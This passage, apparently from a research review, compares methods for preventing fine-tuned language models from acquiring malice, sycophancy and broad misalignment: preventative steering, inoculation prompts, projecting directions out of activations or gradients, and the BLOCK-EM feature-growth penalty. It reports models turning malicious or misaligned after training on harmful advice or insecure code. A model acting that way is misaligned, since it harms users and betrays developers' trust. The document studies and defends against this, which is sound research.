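| Malicious | Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious | Inoculation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Malicious | None, random direction instead | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Normal | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

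Forcing the push along the malice vector to point away from malice cut the malice score from 90.0 to 0.5, while coherence fell only from 89.4 to 81.8. Forcing it towards malice produced a score of 97.7 even on ordinary helpful answers, although coherence was only 47.5. The same operations on a random direction had no effect. The direction of the push along the malice vector can therefore determine whether a model becomes malicious.

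The toy model wrongly predicts the effect of deleting the gradient's malice component. In the toy model, weights that receive no gradient learn nothing, so the model should stay harmless. In the experiment, the unprotected model scored 89.6, practically the same as with its gradient intact. A real model can become malicious through the thousands of other directions in its activations, and updates along those directions can also move the malice component indirectly, because all tokens and directions share the same weights. Nadaf found something similar with a subspace linked to emergent misalignment. Projecting it out of the weight gradient made almost no difference (26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%), whereas projecting it out of the activations prevented the misalignment.

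Deleting this component under steering raised the malice score from 23.6 to 43.2. Steering had prevented 66.4 points of malice in this one-epoch run and still prevented 46.8 after the deletion, so about 70% of its protection did not depend on the component. Under inoculation, deletion changed nothing. The inoculation prompts do bring the push along the malice direction close to zero, but a push of zero gives no protection by itself, since the malice score was still 89.6 in that case. The prompts must therefore protect the model in another way.

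The rest of steering's protection might come from how it changes the gradient. Grant and colleagues measured the difference between the gradients with and without the vector. A single direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of this difference, compared with 38.9% for inoculation prompts. But the cosine between that direction and the malice vector was only 0.254, and they estimated that at most about 8% of the whole change lay along the malice vector. Steering changes the gradient mostly in other directions, and nobody has yet worked out which of them matter.

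The forcing experiments cannot run for long. When Grant and colleagues kept forcing the push away from malice for three epochs, the loss fell to 2.03, then climbed to 7.61, and the model was writing gibberish by the end. Its component along the malice direction went from −22.8 to −859.8, compared with −30.2 under ordinary steering. The toy model accounts for this runaway. Its normal push, 5 − ε − w, shrinks as w approaches its target and changes sign if w goes past it. When the sign is forced to stay negative, the push grows as w falls, so w keeps falling. Steering at strengths of 100 and 500 ended at −862.0 and −982.0, which suggests that the natural restoring push fails when the steering strength is far too large.

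### Whether the vector explains the trait away

A common account of both methods is that the vector or prompt "explains away" the trait. On this account, a model that has temporarily been made malicious assigns higher probability to the malicious answers, so training on them changes it less.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give this idea a general form for training with rewards. A model that maximises a reward r, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from its starting point, ends up with

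π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x. Suppose the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each property of the answer, such as helpfulness, and one of them is an unwanted trait. The exponential then splits into a product of factors, one for each property. If a temporary vector or prompt already multiplies the model's probabilities by the factor for the unwanted trait, training only has to supply the remaining factors. Once the experimenter removes the vector or prompt, the trait's factor goes with it.

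The derivation assumes that the properties contribute independently and that the vector or prompt adds exactly the right factor. Bhalla and colleagues also use it to describe filtering data and subtracting a trait score from the reward. They planted traits such as overconfidence, or a habit of bringing up goblins, in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. All four methods reduced these traits, though filtering individual tokens worked less well on diffuse ones. Other accounts also predict these reductions, so the results do not favour this account over them.

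A more specific test is whether the vector or prompt lowers the loss on the malicious data, as the account implies. Grant and colleagues measured the average loss per answer token before training, in nats (the unit of the natural logarithm):

- Without protection, the loss was 3.703.
- With the malicious inoculation prompts, it was 3.358. The model's probability for the correct next token was therefore about 41% higher on (geometric) average.
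- With neutral prompts, it was 3.831.
- With the malice vector at strength 2, it was 3.968, slightly worse than the 3.938 with a random vector of the same length.

Inoculation prompts fit the account, but steering fits it only at low strengths. The vector lowered the loss on the malicious data at strengths up to 1, most at 0.75, and raised it at higher strengths. Protection still kept improving up to strength 9, so steering protects a model best at strengths where it makes the malicious data harder to predict.

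Even for inoculation, the drop in loss measured before training is not enough to predict how much of a trait will be prevented. On Qwen2.5-14B, a bank of ten prompts and a single prompt lowered the loss by similar amounts (0.629 and 0.678), but the single prompt prevented nearly all the malice and the bank prevented less than a third of it.

The explanation could still hold for steering, because the measured loss is an average over all the answer tokens, and most of them, such as "the" and "and", have nothing to do with malice. A strong vector might lower the loss on the few malicious tokens while raising it on the rest. Grant and colleagues leave measuring these losses separately to future work.

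### How the loss and the gradient are linked

The loss curve and the gradient cosine look like separate pieces of evidence, but calculus ties them together. If the steering strength ε increases by a small amount dε, the activation h(t) at each token moves by v·dε, and the loss changes by (∂L/∂h(t) · v)·dε for each token. Adding up the tokens gives

dL/dε = Σₜ ∂L/∂h(t) · v.

The left side is zero where the loss is lowest, so the total push along v is zero there too. At lower strengths, the loss falls as ε grows, so the sum is negative and the push, which has the opposite sign, amplifies the trait. At higher strengths, the loss rises and the push attenuates the trait. The push therefore reverses at the strength where the loss starts to rise, because beyond that point the vector supplies more of the trait than fits the data.

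The measurements agree with this. On the malicious data, the loss was lowest at strength 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. When Grant and colleagues put the inoculation prompts in front of the same data, the minimum moved down to 0.25 and the sign change moved with it, because the prompts supplied some of the malice and left less for the vector to add. Over 44 such curves, from two vectors, two datasets and various prompts, the cosine changed sign within 0.41 of the minimum, and typically within 0.18. The two points do not match exactly because averaging cosines gives every token equal weight, whatever the size of its gradient. Their agreement confirms that the measurements are sound, but it is not evidence for compensation, because the identity holds for any vector and any smooth loss.

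The location of the minimum allows a rough check of the toy model's numbers. If strength 0.75 corresponds to a dose of 5 in the toy model, then strength 2 corresponds to a dose of about 13. At that dose, the toy model predicts a final component of about −8, compared with +5 without protection. The measured shifts along the malice direction were −7.0 and +5.7 respectively, which is surprisingly close for such a crude model.

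Under the toy model, steering at strength 0.75 should leave no malice, but real models still scored 63.3 for malice at strength 1 and 33.3 at strength 2. The steered model had less of the malice direction in its activations than the original model, yet was still far more malicious. The vector may capture only part of what the malicious answers teach, and steering well past the minimum strength may make up for the parts it misses. That would explain why such high strengths work better, but no experiment has tested it directly.

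### Whether the model ties the trait to a cue

The earlier tests with random vectors and irrelevant prompts showed that an arbitrary cue does not protect the model. A relevant cue might still do so, and for prompts there is good evidence that it contributes to the protection.

Grant and colleagues trained the model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters, so that the data taught two unrelated habits. An inoculation prompt that described one habit also suppressed the other. With a single malicious prompt, the model learned only 2% of the capitalisation it would otherwise have learned. With a single prompt for capitals, which never mentioned malice, it learned only 18% of the malice. Neutral and irrelevant prompts again did almost nothing under every training recipe tried. Training thus seems to attribute most of both habits to a prompt that accounts for only one, as the cue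 account predicts.

The effect depends on the training recipe. When each example used one of three prompts asking for capitals, 80% of the malice remained. With a recipe from earlier work, which uses a higher learning rate, a smaller LoRA and a loss on the answer tokens only, a single prompt asking for capitals left 79%. Developers therefore partly control how much an inoculation prompt works as a cue. The vector seems more precise than inoculation prompts in at least one case. On data that taught Spanish and capitals together, a capital-letters vector at strength 1 stopped the model from learning capitals but still let it learn Spanish. Inoculation prompts against capitals blocked both, however many prompts were used. The malice vector was less selective at high strengths.

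The protection from both methods also depended partly on the system prompt used in training, which is another sign that a cue is involved. But a cue cannot explain how steering removes malice that a model already has. That malice was present before the vector was added, so the model should not link the two, and more training on malicious answers should not reduce it. In the toy model, the removal follows directly from the overshoot.

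The gradient measurements help explain why inoculation prompts remove so little. On the milder malicious data, C was +0.0141 for the original model and −0.0039 for a malicious model that had already learned the trait, because that model already predicted the data well. For the malicious model, C ranged from −0.0062 to −0.0139 with single inoculation prompts and was −0.0414 with steering at strength 2. Prompting a malicious model to be malicious probably changes little, whereas the steering vector adds the same amount to any model.

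### Predicting which vector protects against which trait

If the sign of the push matters, measuring the gradient before training might show whether a vector made for one trait also protects against another. This takes one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred sequences, which is far less compute than a training run.

Before training, Grant and colleagues added a malice vector and a sycophancy vector separately to the original model and measured the push along both trait directions. The malice vector at strength 5 produced a strongly attenuating push along both, with cosines that reached −0.037 or lower at some layer. The sycophancy vector produced a strongly attenuating push along its own direction, with cosines down to −0.044, but the push along the malice direction at layer 20 stayed amplifying, at +0.007. These measurements predicted that the malice vector would protect against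 sycophancy but the sycophancy vector would not protect against malice.

Training confirmed this. At strength 5, the malice vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered the malice score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in the amount of steering does not explain the gap.

The malice vector was a weak substitute for the sycophancy vector, though. At strength 1.5, the sycophancy vector did slightly better against sycophancy, with a score of 56.2, than the malice vector did at strength 5. The comparison also covers only one pair of traits on one model, and an interpretation with no predictive value could match one asymmetry by chance.

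### Where the gradient reading misleads

The next table shows the measurements for seven traits and four models alongside the results of steering at the strengths used in the main comparison. The last column gives the percentage by which steering lowered the score from unprotected training.

| Model | Trait | Cosine without protection | Cosine with steering | Fall in trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
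| Qwen2.5-7B | Malice | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | +0.0090 | −0.0436 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Optimism | +0.0062 | −0.0331 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pirate speech | +0.0233 | −0.0517 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answering in Spanish | +0.0011 | +0.0015 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | +0.0055 | −0.0238 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Malice | +0.0186 | −0.0233 | 53% |
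| Qwen2.5-14B | Malice | +0.0112 | −0.0248 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Malice | +0.0034 | −0.0646 | 39% |

Steering reversed the push, making it attenuating, in nine of the ten rows, so the reversal is a regular effect of the method. The size of the reversal is a poor guide to how well the method works. Hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B had one of the largest reversals but the smallest fall in the trait score. Llama had an even larger reversal, yet a single inoculation prompt prevented far more malice there than steering did, while shifting the cosine by only 0.0098.

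Spanish is the opposite case, since steering blocked it completely although the cosine barely moved. The strength used, 2, falls in a narrow range where the loss briefly stops rising, so the push averages out to almost nothing. The cosine was −0.0923 at strength 1.5 and −0.0534 at strength 3. Someone who measured it only at strength 2 would have wrongly expected steering to fail.

The reading without protection can also mislead. For sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B, it was slightly attenuating from the start, which should mean that the data do not push the model towards sycophancy. Yet the model learned the trait almost completely, and steering still reduced it. Hallucination on Qwen3-4B also started out attenuating. Grant and colleagues took this as a sign that steering had nothing to reverse, and steering did fail. On the same model, steering reversed the push towards pirate speech, and it worked.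 For these two traits on Qwen3-4B, they averaged the gradients before taking the cosine, so the readings are not directly comparable with those in the table. Even so, steering worked for one trait that started out attenuating and failed for another. A developer can use the reading to spot vectors that are unlikely to help, such as a sycophancy vector against malice, but still needs a training run to choose a steering strength or to decide between steering and prompts.

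## Training experiments that project the direction out or steer away from it

Subtracting a fixed amount of the malice vector during training roughly doubled broad misalignment. Projecting the direction out, so that the activations have no component along it, reduced misalignment on four models, in one case to zero. If adding the vector protects a model because the weights no longer have to supply the trait, then removing the direction during training should make misalignment worse, which happened only with subtraction.

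### Directions from a misaligned model

In the concept ablation method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced, the developer first completes the fine-tuning that produces the unwanted trait and compares the resulting model with the original. The comparison yields candidate directions, either principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder features. A person interprets the candidates and picks the unwanted ones. The developer then fine-tunes while projecting those directions out, and tests the model without the projection.

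Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report that misalignment from insecure code fell about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. It matters that a person interprets the components before they are removed. According to Nadaf, when Casademunt and colleagues removed the leading principal components without interpreting them, the model lost both the misalignment and the skill it was meant to learn. They also found that including 100 harmless examples in the training data worked as well as the projection. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot change the data.

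### Directions from the untouched model

Nadaf took his directions from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so his version does not require a misaligned model. Using his paired readings of identical text, he found up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 and saved them before fine-tuning. He then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice while projecting the directions out at every token on every forward pass (the computation that turns text into predictions). This fixes at most 4 of the 5,120 dimensions at zero at each of the three layers.

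Each trained model gave 700 answers, 50 to each of eight standard questions and 4 to each of 75 others. The table gives the misalignment rate averaged over the 83 questions. Each of the first three rows pools three training runs, and each of the other rows is based on 700 answers.

| Training data | Projected out during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | Nothing | 27.7% |
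| Risky financial advice | Nadaf's subspace | 0.0% |
| Risky financial advice | Random subspace of the same rank | 27.5% |
| Risky financial advice | Nadaf's subspace without its overlap with the assistant direction | 0.0% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | Nothing | 25.9% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | Nadaf's subspace | 0.0% |

The unprotected model gave misaligned answers to 58 of the 83 questions, and the protected model to none. The protected model also remained coherent, scoring 96.3 on coherence, compared with 85.9 for the unprotected model. The unprotected model had reached 30.0% misalignment a quarter of the way through the epoch, while the protected model stayed at 0.0% at all four points where Nadaf tested it. The protection also lasted through a second epoch, unlike the protection from the penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested.

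However, the protected model did not give bad financial advice either. The projection may have stopped it from learning the trained behaviour at all, not only from generalising it.

Nadaf also checked whether the projection prevented misalignment by damaging the model's default assistant character. Earlier work had found an assistant direction, along which activations differ between this character and others. Nadaf's directions overlap with it substantially, with an average cosine of 0.565 over the three layers, so he removed the overlap from his subspace and repeated the training with what remained. Misalignment was again 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the unprotected model, so the protection does not depend on the overlap.

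The random control is less informative. Four random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length. Nadaf's directions contain much more, because the model uses them. The control therefore rules out that removing any four directions prevents misalignment, but removing any four heavily used directions still might. Nadaf did not run a control with directions that the model uses as heavily as his. He also drew only one random subspace, so the three runs behind the 27.5% measure variation between training runs, not between random subspaces.

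### The same projection after training

Projecting the subspace out of a model that is already misaligned has a weaker effect. Nadaf applied the projection to a published misaligned version of the same model while it generated answers, and misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf reports a relative reduction of 36.0%, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. Projecting out a random subspace gave a misalignment rate of 28.2%.

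Nadaf offers two possible explanations but cannot choose between them. The finished model may express its misalignment partly through other directions, or projecting at three layers during generation may be a weaker intervention than projecting throughout training. Experiments by Soligo and colleagues (2025), which Nadaf cites, give some support to the second explanation. They took a direction from a misaligned model and removed it from the activations. This lowered misalignment from 17% to 4% when done at one layer, and to 0.25% when done at every layer.

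Drake and Eberstadt found a similar dependence on layers. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then projected out the model's own misalignment direction, which is the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Projecting at the most effective group of layers cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Projecting at all layers cut it to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Projecting out a random direction, or the direction from a model trained on insecure code, left the rate at about 22%. Drake and Eberstadt ran these projections on a finished model and did a separate training-time experiment, but Nadaf cites the fall to 9.8% as a result of projection during training.

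### Projecting the direction out of the weight updates

Nadaf used the same subspace to test a more direct form of protection, which was to stop the weights from changing along the unwanted directions. He trained a LoRA on only the two types of weight matrix that write into the residual stream. At each training step, he removed the part of the gradient that would have made the LoRA write into the subspace. The model became just as misaligned (26.6%) as it did when he trained the same LoRA without this filter (26.7%).

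This contrast matters more for explaining the protection than the fall to 0.0% does. If misalignment arose because training wrote the trait directly into these directions, the filter should have prevented it. The filter probably failed because the model's original weights, as well as the LoRA, write into the subspace. What the original weights write depends on the activations they receive. Training can change those activations along thousands of other directions, so the component along the subspace can still grow.

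Nadaf also ran the opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient that writes into the subspace. Training could then change the LoRA's writes in at most 12 dimensions, yet 11.5% of answers were misaligned. Writing directly into the subspace can produce some misalignment, but ordinary training does not depend on it.

Nadaf got slightly better results by preventing a new fine-tuning run from writing into a subspace built from the weight updates of three published misaligned models. The log-probability margin in favour of misaligned answers fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and Nadaf does not claim that the judge's ratings show a specific effect.

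The gradient experiments on malice support the same conclusion. Grant and colleagues deleted the activation gradient's component along the malice direction, but this did not prevent malice. Projecting a direction out of the activations removes its component both from the activations that later layers receive on the forward pass and from the gradient that flows back to the earlier layers on the backward pass. The deletion changed only the backward pass. Nadaf's weight filter also left the forward pass unchanged and gave no protection. Projection therefore probably protects by hiding the component from the later layers.

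This inference combines different experiments. Grant and colleagues trained a 7B model on openly malicious answers and used a malice direction, while Nadaf trained a 14B model on bad advice and used small subspaces at three layers. Both trained LoRAs on the same seven types of weight matrix in their activation experiments, but Nadaf's weight filter used only two of the seven, so he compares each intervention with its own control. Testing the activation projection, the gradient deletion and the weight filter in a single set-up would be a much stronger test.

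### A second test, on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while projecting their misalignment direction out at a group of late layers on every forward pass. They used a rank-32 LoRA because full fine-tuning on this data made only 0.3% of answers misaligned, which left almost nothing to prevent.

Without protection, 38 of 800 answers (4.75%) were misaligned. With the misalignment direction projected out, 13 of 800 (1.6%) were, compared with 35 of 800 (4.4%) for a random direction. Because the random direction left the rate almost unchanged, the reduction probably depends on the misalignment direction. Its size is uncertain, since the counts are small and each condition had only one training run. Unlike Nadaf's model, the protected model still learned most of its narrow task, writing insecure code.

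The protection is also less complete than Nadaf's, which has several possible explanations. Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction instead of up to four at each layer, and worked at different layers of a larger model. They also took the direction from the answers of misaligned models, as Casademunt and colleagues did, but did not need anyone to interpret a list of candidates.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the protection by how the misalignment direction affects the training loss. Before training, they moved the activations along this direction and measured the change in loss on insecure code. The loss fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. They conclude that a low-rank LoRA, which has little capacity to learn the coding task separately, easily lowers the loss by making the model more misaligned. Projecting the direction out removes this option, so the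 model has to learn the task another way. The slope for secure code was also steep, at −0.37, even though secure code produces hardly any misalignment. Most of the slope is therefore not specific to insecure code, and a steep slope does not by itself predict misalignment.

### Steering away during training

Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the misalignment direction by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations during training. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, because insecure code barely misaligns a model of that size. In the first run, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4.

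Over three training runs, misalignment averaged 24.2% without steering and 49.7% with steering at strength 4, rising by 23 to 27 percentage points in each run. Nadaf cites an earlier account of the experiment based on a single run, and the two further runs support it. Steering along a random direction of the same length, a different one for each run, left misalignment at 15.5 to 19.4%, no higher than without steering. The increase therefore depends on the direction, not on disturbing the activations in general.

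Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to compensation, in which the weights learn extra misalignment to offset what the experimenter subtracts and keep it after the subtraction stops. The toy model with one number predicts this for steering away, and predicts that the excess grows in proportion to the strength. In the first run, misalignment rose by about 14 points at strength 2 and 27 points at strength 4. This fits the prediction, although a misalignment rate need not be proportional to a component of the activations.

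Drake and Eberstadt generalize from the result, arguing that removing the direction helps with training data whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, and can backfire with openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Nadaf's experiments count against this, because risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice are openly harmful too, and projection eliminated the misalignment from both. The difference between subtracting and projecting explains the result better.

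Nadaf reasons that only the difference between projection and steering can explain Drake and Eberstadt's opposite results, because they used both operations with the same kind of data and the same fine-tuning method. This explanation is not yet proven. In that comparison, Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out of a finished 32B model but steered a 7B model during training. Nadaf's own runs used LoRA on a 14B model. The missing experiment is full fine-tuning of a 7B model on bad medical advice while the direction is projected out.

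Drake and Eberstadt also steered towards the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, which produced no more broad misalignment than steering towards a random direction. They conclude that moving the activations along the direction during training is not enough to give the model the trait. The compensation account predicts the same result.

### Why adding and removing can both prevent a trait

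For a given activation, projecting a direction out can be the same operation as preventative steering, though the two seem to be opposites. With a unit vector v, projection changes the activation h by −(h·v)v. If the component h·v is −7, projection adds 7v, which is the same as steering towards the trait at strength 7, and if the component is +5, projection subtracts 5v, which is the same as steering away from the trait at strength 5.

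Either case is possible because a component of zero does not mean that the trait is absent. The usual difference of means determines the direction but not where zero falls along it. In the earlier example with two-entry activations, the malicious answers average 3.4 along v and the neutral ones −1.6. Projection would set both averages to zero, lowering the malicious one by 3.4 and raising the neutral one by 1.6, so it would move a well-behaved model towards malice.

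The next table shows what each operation does to a component of −7 or +5 along a unit direction, and what happened to broad misalignment when researchers used it in training. The strength of 3 is illustrative. The evidence for adding the direction comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who found it very effective at preventing broad misalignment from training on bad code, legal, medical and security data.

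| Operation during training | Component of −7 | Component of +5 | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3v | −4 | +8 | Largely prevented (Kaczér and colleagues) |
| Subtract 3v | −10 | +2 | 24.2% to 49.7% at strength 4 (Drake and Eberstadt, 7B) |
| Project v out | 0 | 0 | 27.7% to 0.0% (Nadaf, 14B); 4.75% to 1.6% (Drake and Eberstadt, 32B) |
| Project v out of the weight gradient only | −7 at the start | +5 at the start | 26.7% to 26.6% (Nadaf, 14B) |

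The toy model shows how a fixed addition differs from a projection. Let b be the original model's component along v, and suppose again that the training answers are easiest to predict when the component is 5 higher, at b + 5. Under steering, the total still depends on what the weights contribute, so they adjust until it reaches b + 5. Under projection, the component is zero whatever the weights do, and the loss is

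½(b + 5)²,

which does not depend on the weights. They receive no gradient and learn nothing along v, whether b is negative or positive.

The value of b still matters because it sets how badly the model predicts the training answers. With b = −7, the loss is 2. The later layers receive slightly more of the trait than the answers require, so there is little left to learn. With b = +5, the loss is 50. The later layers receive far too little of the trait, so a real model would be under strong pressure to learn it through other directions. Grant and colleagues' deletion experiment is evidence that a model can do this. Projection should therefore protect a model well if its activations start on the negative side and poorly if they start far on the positive side.

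It is unknown whether real models start on the negative side. Nadaf came closest to measuring this. Before training, he compared the size of the model's components along his directions with the typical size of its activations at the same layer. At least one component was 5% of that size or more, so he kept projection as the main experiment. If all had been smaller, he would have treated projection as having almost no effect and relied mainly on adding the directions. But he used absolute values, which do not show whether projection added to the trait or subtracted from it. A limited search found no signed measurements and no paper that tests this account.

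Some of Nadaf's results suggest that the account is incomplete even if b is negative. Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model reduced its misalignment, so projection probably removed some of the trait, which would mean that the model's component was above zero. If the original model's component was below zero, projection during training would act like a weak dose of steering, because raising the component to zero would supply only part of the increase needed to fit the data. Weak doses left much of the malice in place in Grant and colleagues' experiments, but Nadaf's projection during training left no misalignment.

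The remaining protection could come from something that projection does and adding does not. Adding a fixed vector shifts the component by the same amount at every token, so later layers can still use the differences between tokens. Projection removes those differences, so later layers can't learn to rely on them. An experimenter could separate the two effects by holding the component at the original model's average value instead of at zero, which would remove the differences between tokens without shifting the average. If misalignment still disappeared, the shift in the average would not be the reason projection works.

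## Training experiments that penalise growth of misalignment features

BLOCK-EM (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) penalises the growth of 20 sparse autoencoder features during fine-tuning. This cut broad misalignment by 93% on average over six kinds of harmful training data, and the models still learned most of their narrow task. A growth penalty measures change from the original model's activations, so unlike a projection, it does not depend on where zero falls along a direction.

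Most experiments fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, using a rank-16 LoRA. The autoencoder, from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes the activations after the 20th of the model's 32 layers and has about 131,000 features.

### Choosing the features

As in concept ablation, the developer must first produce a misaligned model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned one on the financial data without protection and compared it with the original on 44 prompts that test for general misalignment. They chose the features in three stages:

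1. **Compare the two models.** They averaged each feature's activation over the prompts in both models and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. **Test whether each feature changes behaviour.** They steered the original model in the direction the feature had moved and measured how much misalignment this induced. They then steered the misaligned model the opposite way and measured how much this repaired. The sum of the two effects is the feature's score, and they kept the best 40 from each group of 250.
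3. **Calibrate the strength.** Some features break the model's text at strengths that others tolerate. For each remaining feature, they tried a range of strengths and used the largest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They scored the features again at these strengths and kept the best 20.

The second stage is needed because a feature can rise during bad fine-tuning without causing any misalignment. Testing 500 features on two models with 44 prompts takes at least 44,000 answers, and testing all 131,000 would take more than 11 million. The first stage makes the search practical, but it discards any feature that affects misalignment without changing much during fine-tuning.

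With the 10% limit, which keeps nonsense from counting as repair, the 20 chosen features averaged a combined induction and repair score of 24 percentage points. A typical feature therefore has only partial control over the trait.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released their feature sets, so a developer who fine-tunes the same Llama model can skip the search.

### Features that protect the model

The selection includes features that weaken as well as those that grow, because bad fine-tuning also weakens some features that support good behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features that weakened most when GPT-4o was learning from bad advice. Strengthening some of them made misaligned models behave well again. Strengthening the one that had weakened most worked best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the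 misaligned models. This feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and weakening it makes answers more whimsical and less practical. OpenAI concludes that it represents the model's default assistant character.

Many of these features could repair a misaligned model but could barely make a well-behaved one misaligned. BLOCK-EM's scoring disfavours such features because it rewards inducing misalignment as well as repairing it. For the main set of 20, Ustaomeroglu and Qu also required every feature to have some effect in both directions, then ranked them by repair alone. They saw no meaningful difference between this ranking and the combined score. A variant that ranked the second-stage candidates by induction alone did poorly, which fits OpenAI's finding that some useful features can only repair.

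### The penalty

During protected fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_block,

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty is

L_block = average over answer tokens t of [ Σ(k in K⁺) max(0, zₖ(t) − z⁰ₖ(t))² + Σ(k in K⁻) max(0, z⁰ₖ(t) − zₖ(t))² ].

Here zₖ(t) and z⁰ₖ(t) are the activations of feature k at token t in the model being trained and in its frozen copy. K⁺ contains the chosen features that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those that fell. The first sum penalises increases in K⁺ features above their level in the frozen copy, and the second penalises decreases in K⁻ features below it. The max function sets the penalty to zero for changes in the opposite direction. Because the changes are squared, the penalty is almost zero for very small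 changes and large for big ones. The average covers the tokens in the training answers but not the prompts.

This example uses invented activations for one feature at four tokens. The last two columns show the penalty on these activations if the feature belongs to K⁺ and if it belongs to K⁻.

| Token | Original model | Model in training | Penalty if in K⁺ | Penalty if in K⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
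| 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

If the feature is in K⁺, the penalty applies only at tokens 1 and 4, where the feature has risen. The fall at token 3 does not offset the rise at token 1. If the feature is in K⁻, the penalty applies only at token 3. It can never apply at token 1, because the feature starts at zero there and this autoencoder's activations cannot be negative.

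With λ = 1,000, an average K⁺ penalty of 0.025 adds 25 to the loss. The ordinary loss per token is usually a few units at most, so training would quickly undo the feature changes that caused the penalty. A feature rise of 0.03 at every token would add only 0.9. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs, training kept the penalty close to zero at every weight they tried, so the chosen features barely moved in the penalised direction.

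The penalty costs one extra forward pass through the frozen copy for each batch, plus the autoencoder's computation. The copy needs no backward pass.

### Results on bad financial advice

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the fine-tuned models on 29 prompts that they had not used to select features. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, rated each coherent answer from 1 to 5 for severity, with 4 or 5 counting as misaligned. Satirical and off-topic answers counted as incoherent. The rates below are averages over both judges and three training runs.

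The original model gave no misaligned answers, but after ordinary fine-tuning 40% of its answers were misaligned. A penalty weight of 1,000 lowered this to 21% with negligible incoherence. A weight of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Refusals stayed rare throughout, so the penalty did not reduce misalignment by making the models refuse to answer.

The penalty worked better on the 44 prompts used to select the features than on the 29 new ones. Some of the selected features probably matter more for those 44 prompts than for misalignment in general, so the results on the new prompts are a fairer measure of the penalty.

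The protected models still gave incorrect financial advice, as they were trained to. Task adherence stayed high in all three runs even at large penalty weights, and the ordinary loss ended only slightly higher than without the penalty. Nadaf's projected model, by contrast, stopped giving bad financial advice altogether. The two experiments used different base models and different ways of finding directions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of replacing a projection with a penalty. The penalty results do show that broad misalignment can sometimes be prevented without preventing the narrow behaviour.

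Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better result when they froze the layers after the penalised one. A penalty on the activations after layer 20 sends gradients only to the first 20 layers. Layers 21 to 32 receive gradients only from the ordinary loss, so they can learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that the penalty has kept harmless. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% without the penalty to 3% with it. Incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even at a penalty weight of 50,000.

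Freezing the later layers had little effect by itself. Without a penalty, the frozen model was still 38% misaligned, so changes in the first 20 layers are enough to produce most of the misalignment. The freezing result also suggests that much of the incoherence at high penalty weights came from the later layers adapting to the penalised activations, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not test this explanation.

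### Transfer to other data and other models

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the 20 features chosen on financial advice to protect models trained on bad health, legal, career, educational and car advice, and on code with security holes. A penalty weight of 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93% over these six domains and two training runs. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and task adherence fell by 4.14% in relative terms, for example from 50% to about 48%. Each test set for task adherence had only 30 to 100 prompts, so that drop may be noise.

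The weight of 13,000 was one of a range tested on the same 29 prompts, so the 93% may slightly overstate the effect. However, misalignment fell in every domain, and the pattern held across the range. Features chosen on bad health advice also reduced misalignment from financial advice, so transfer worked in both directions.

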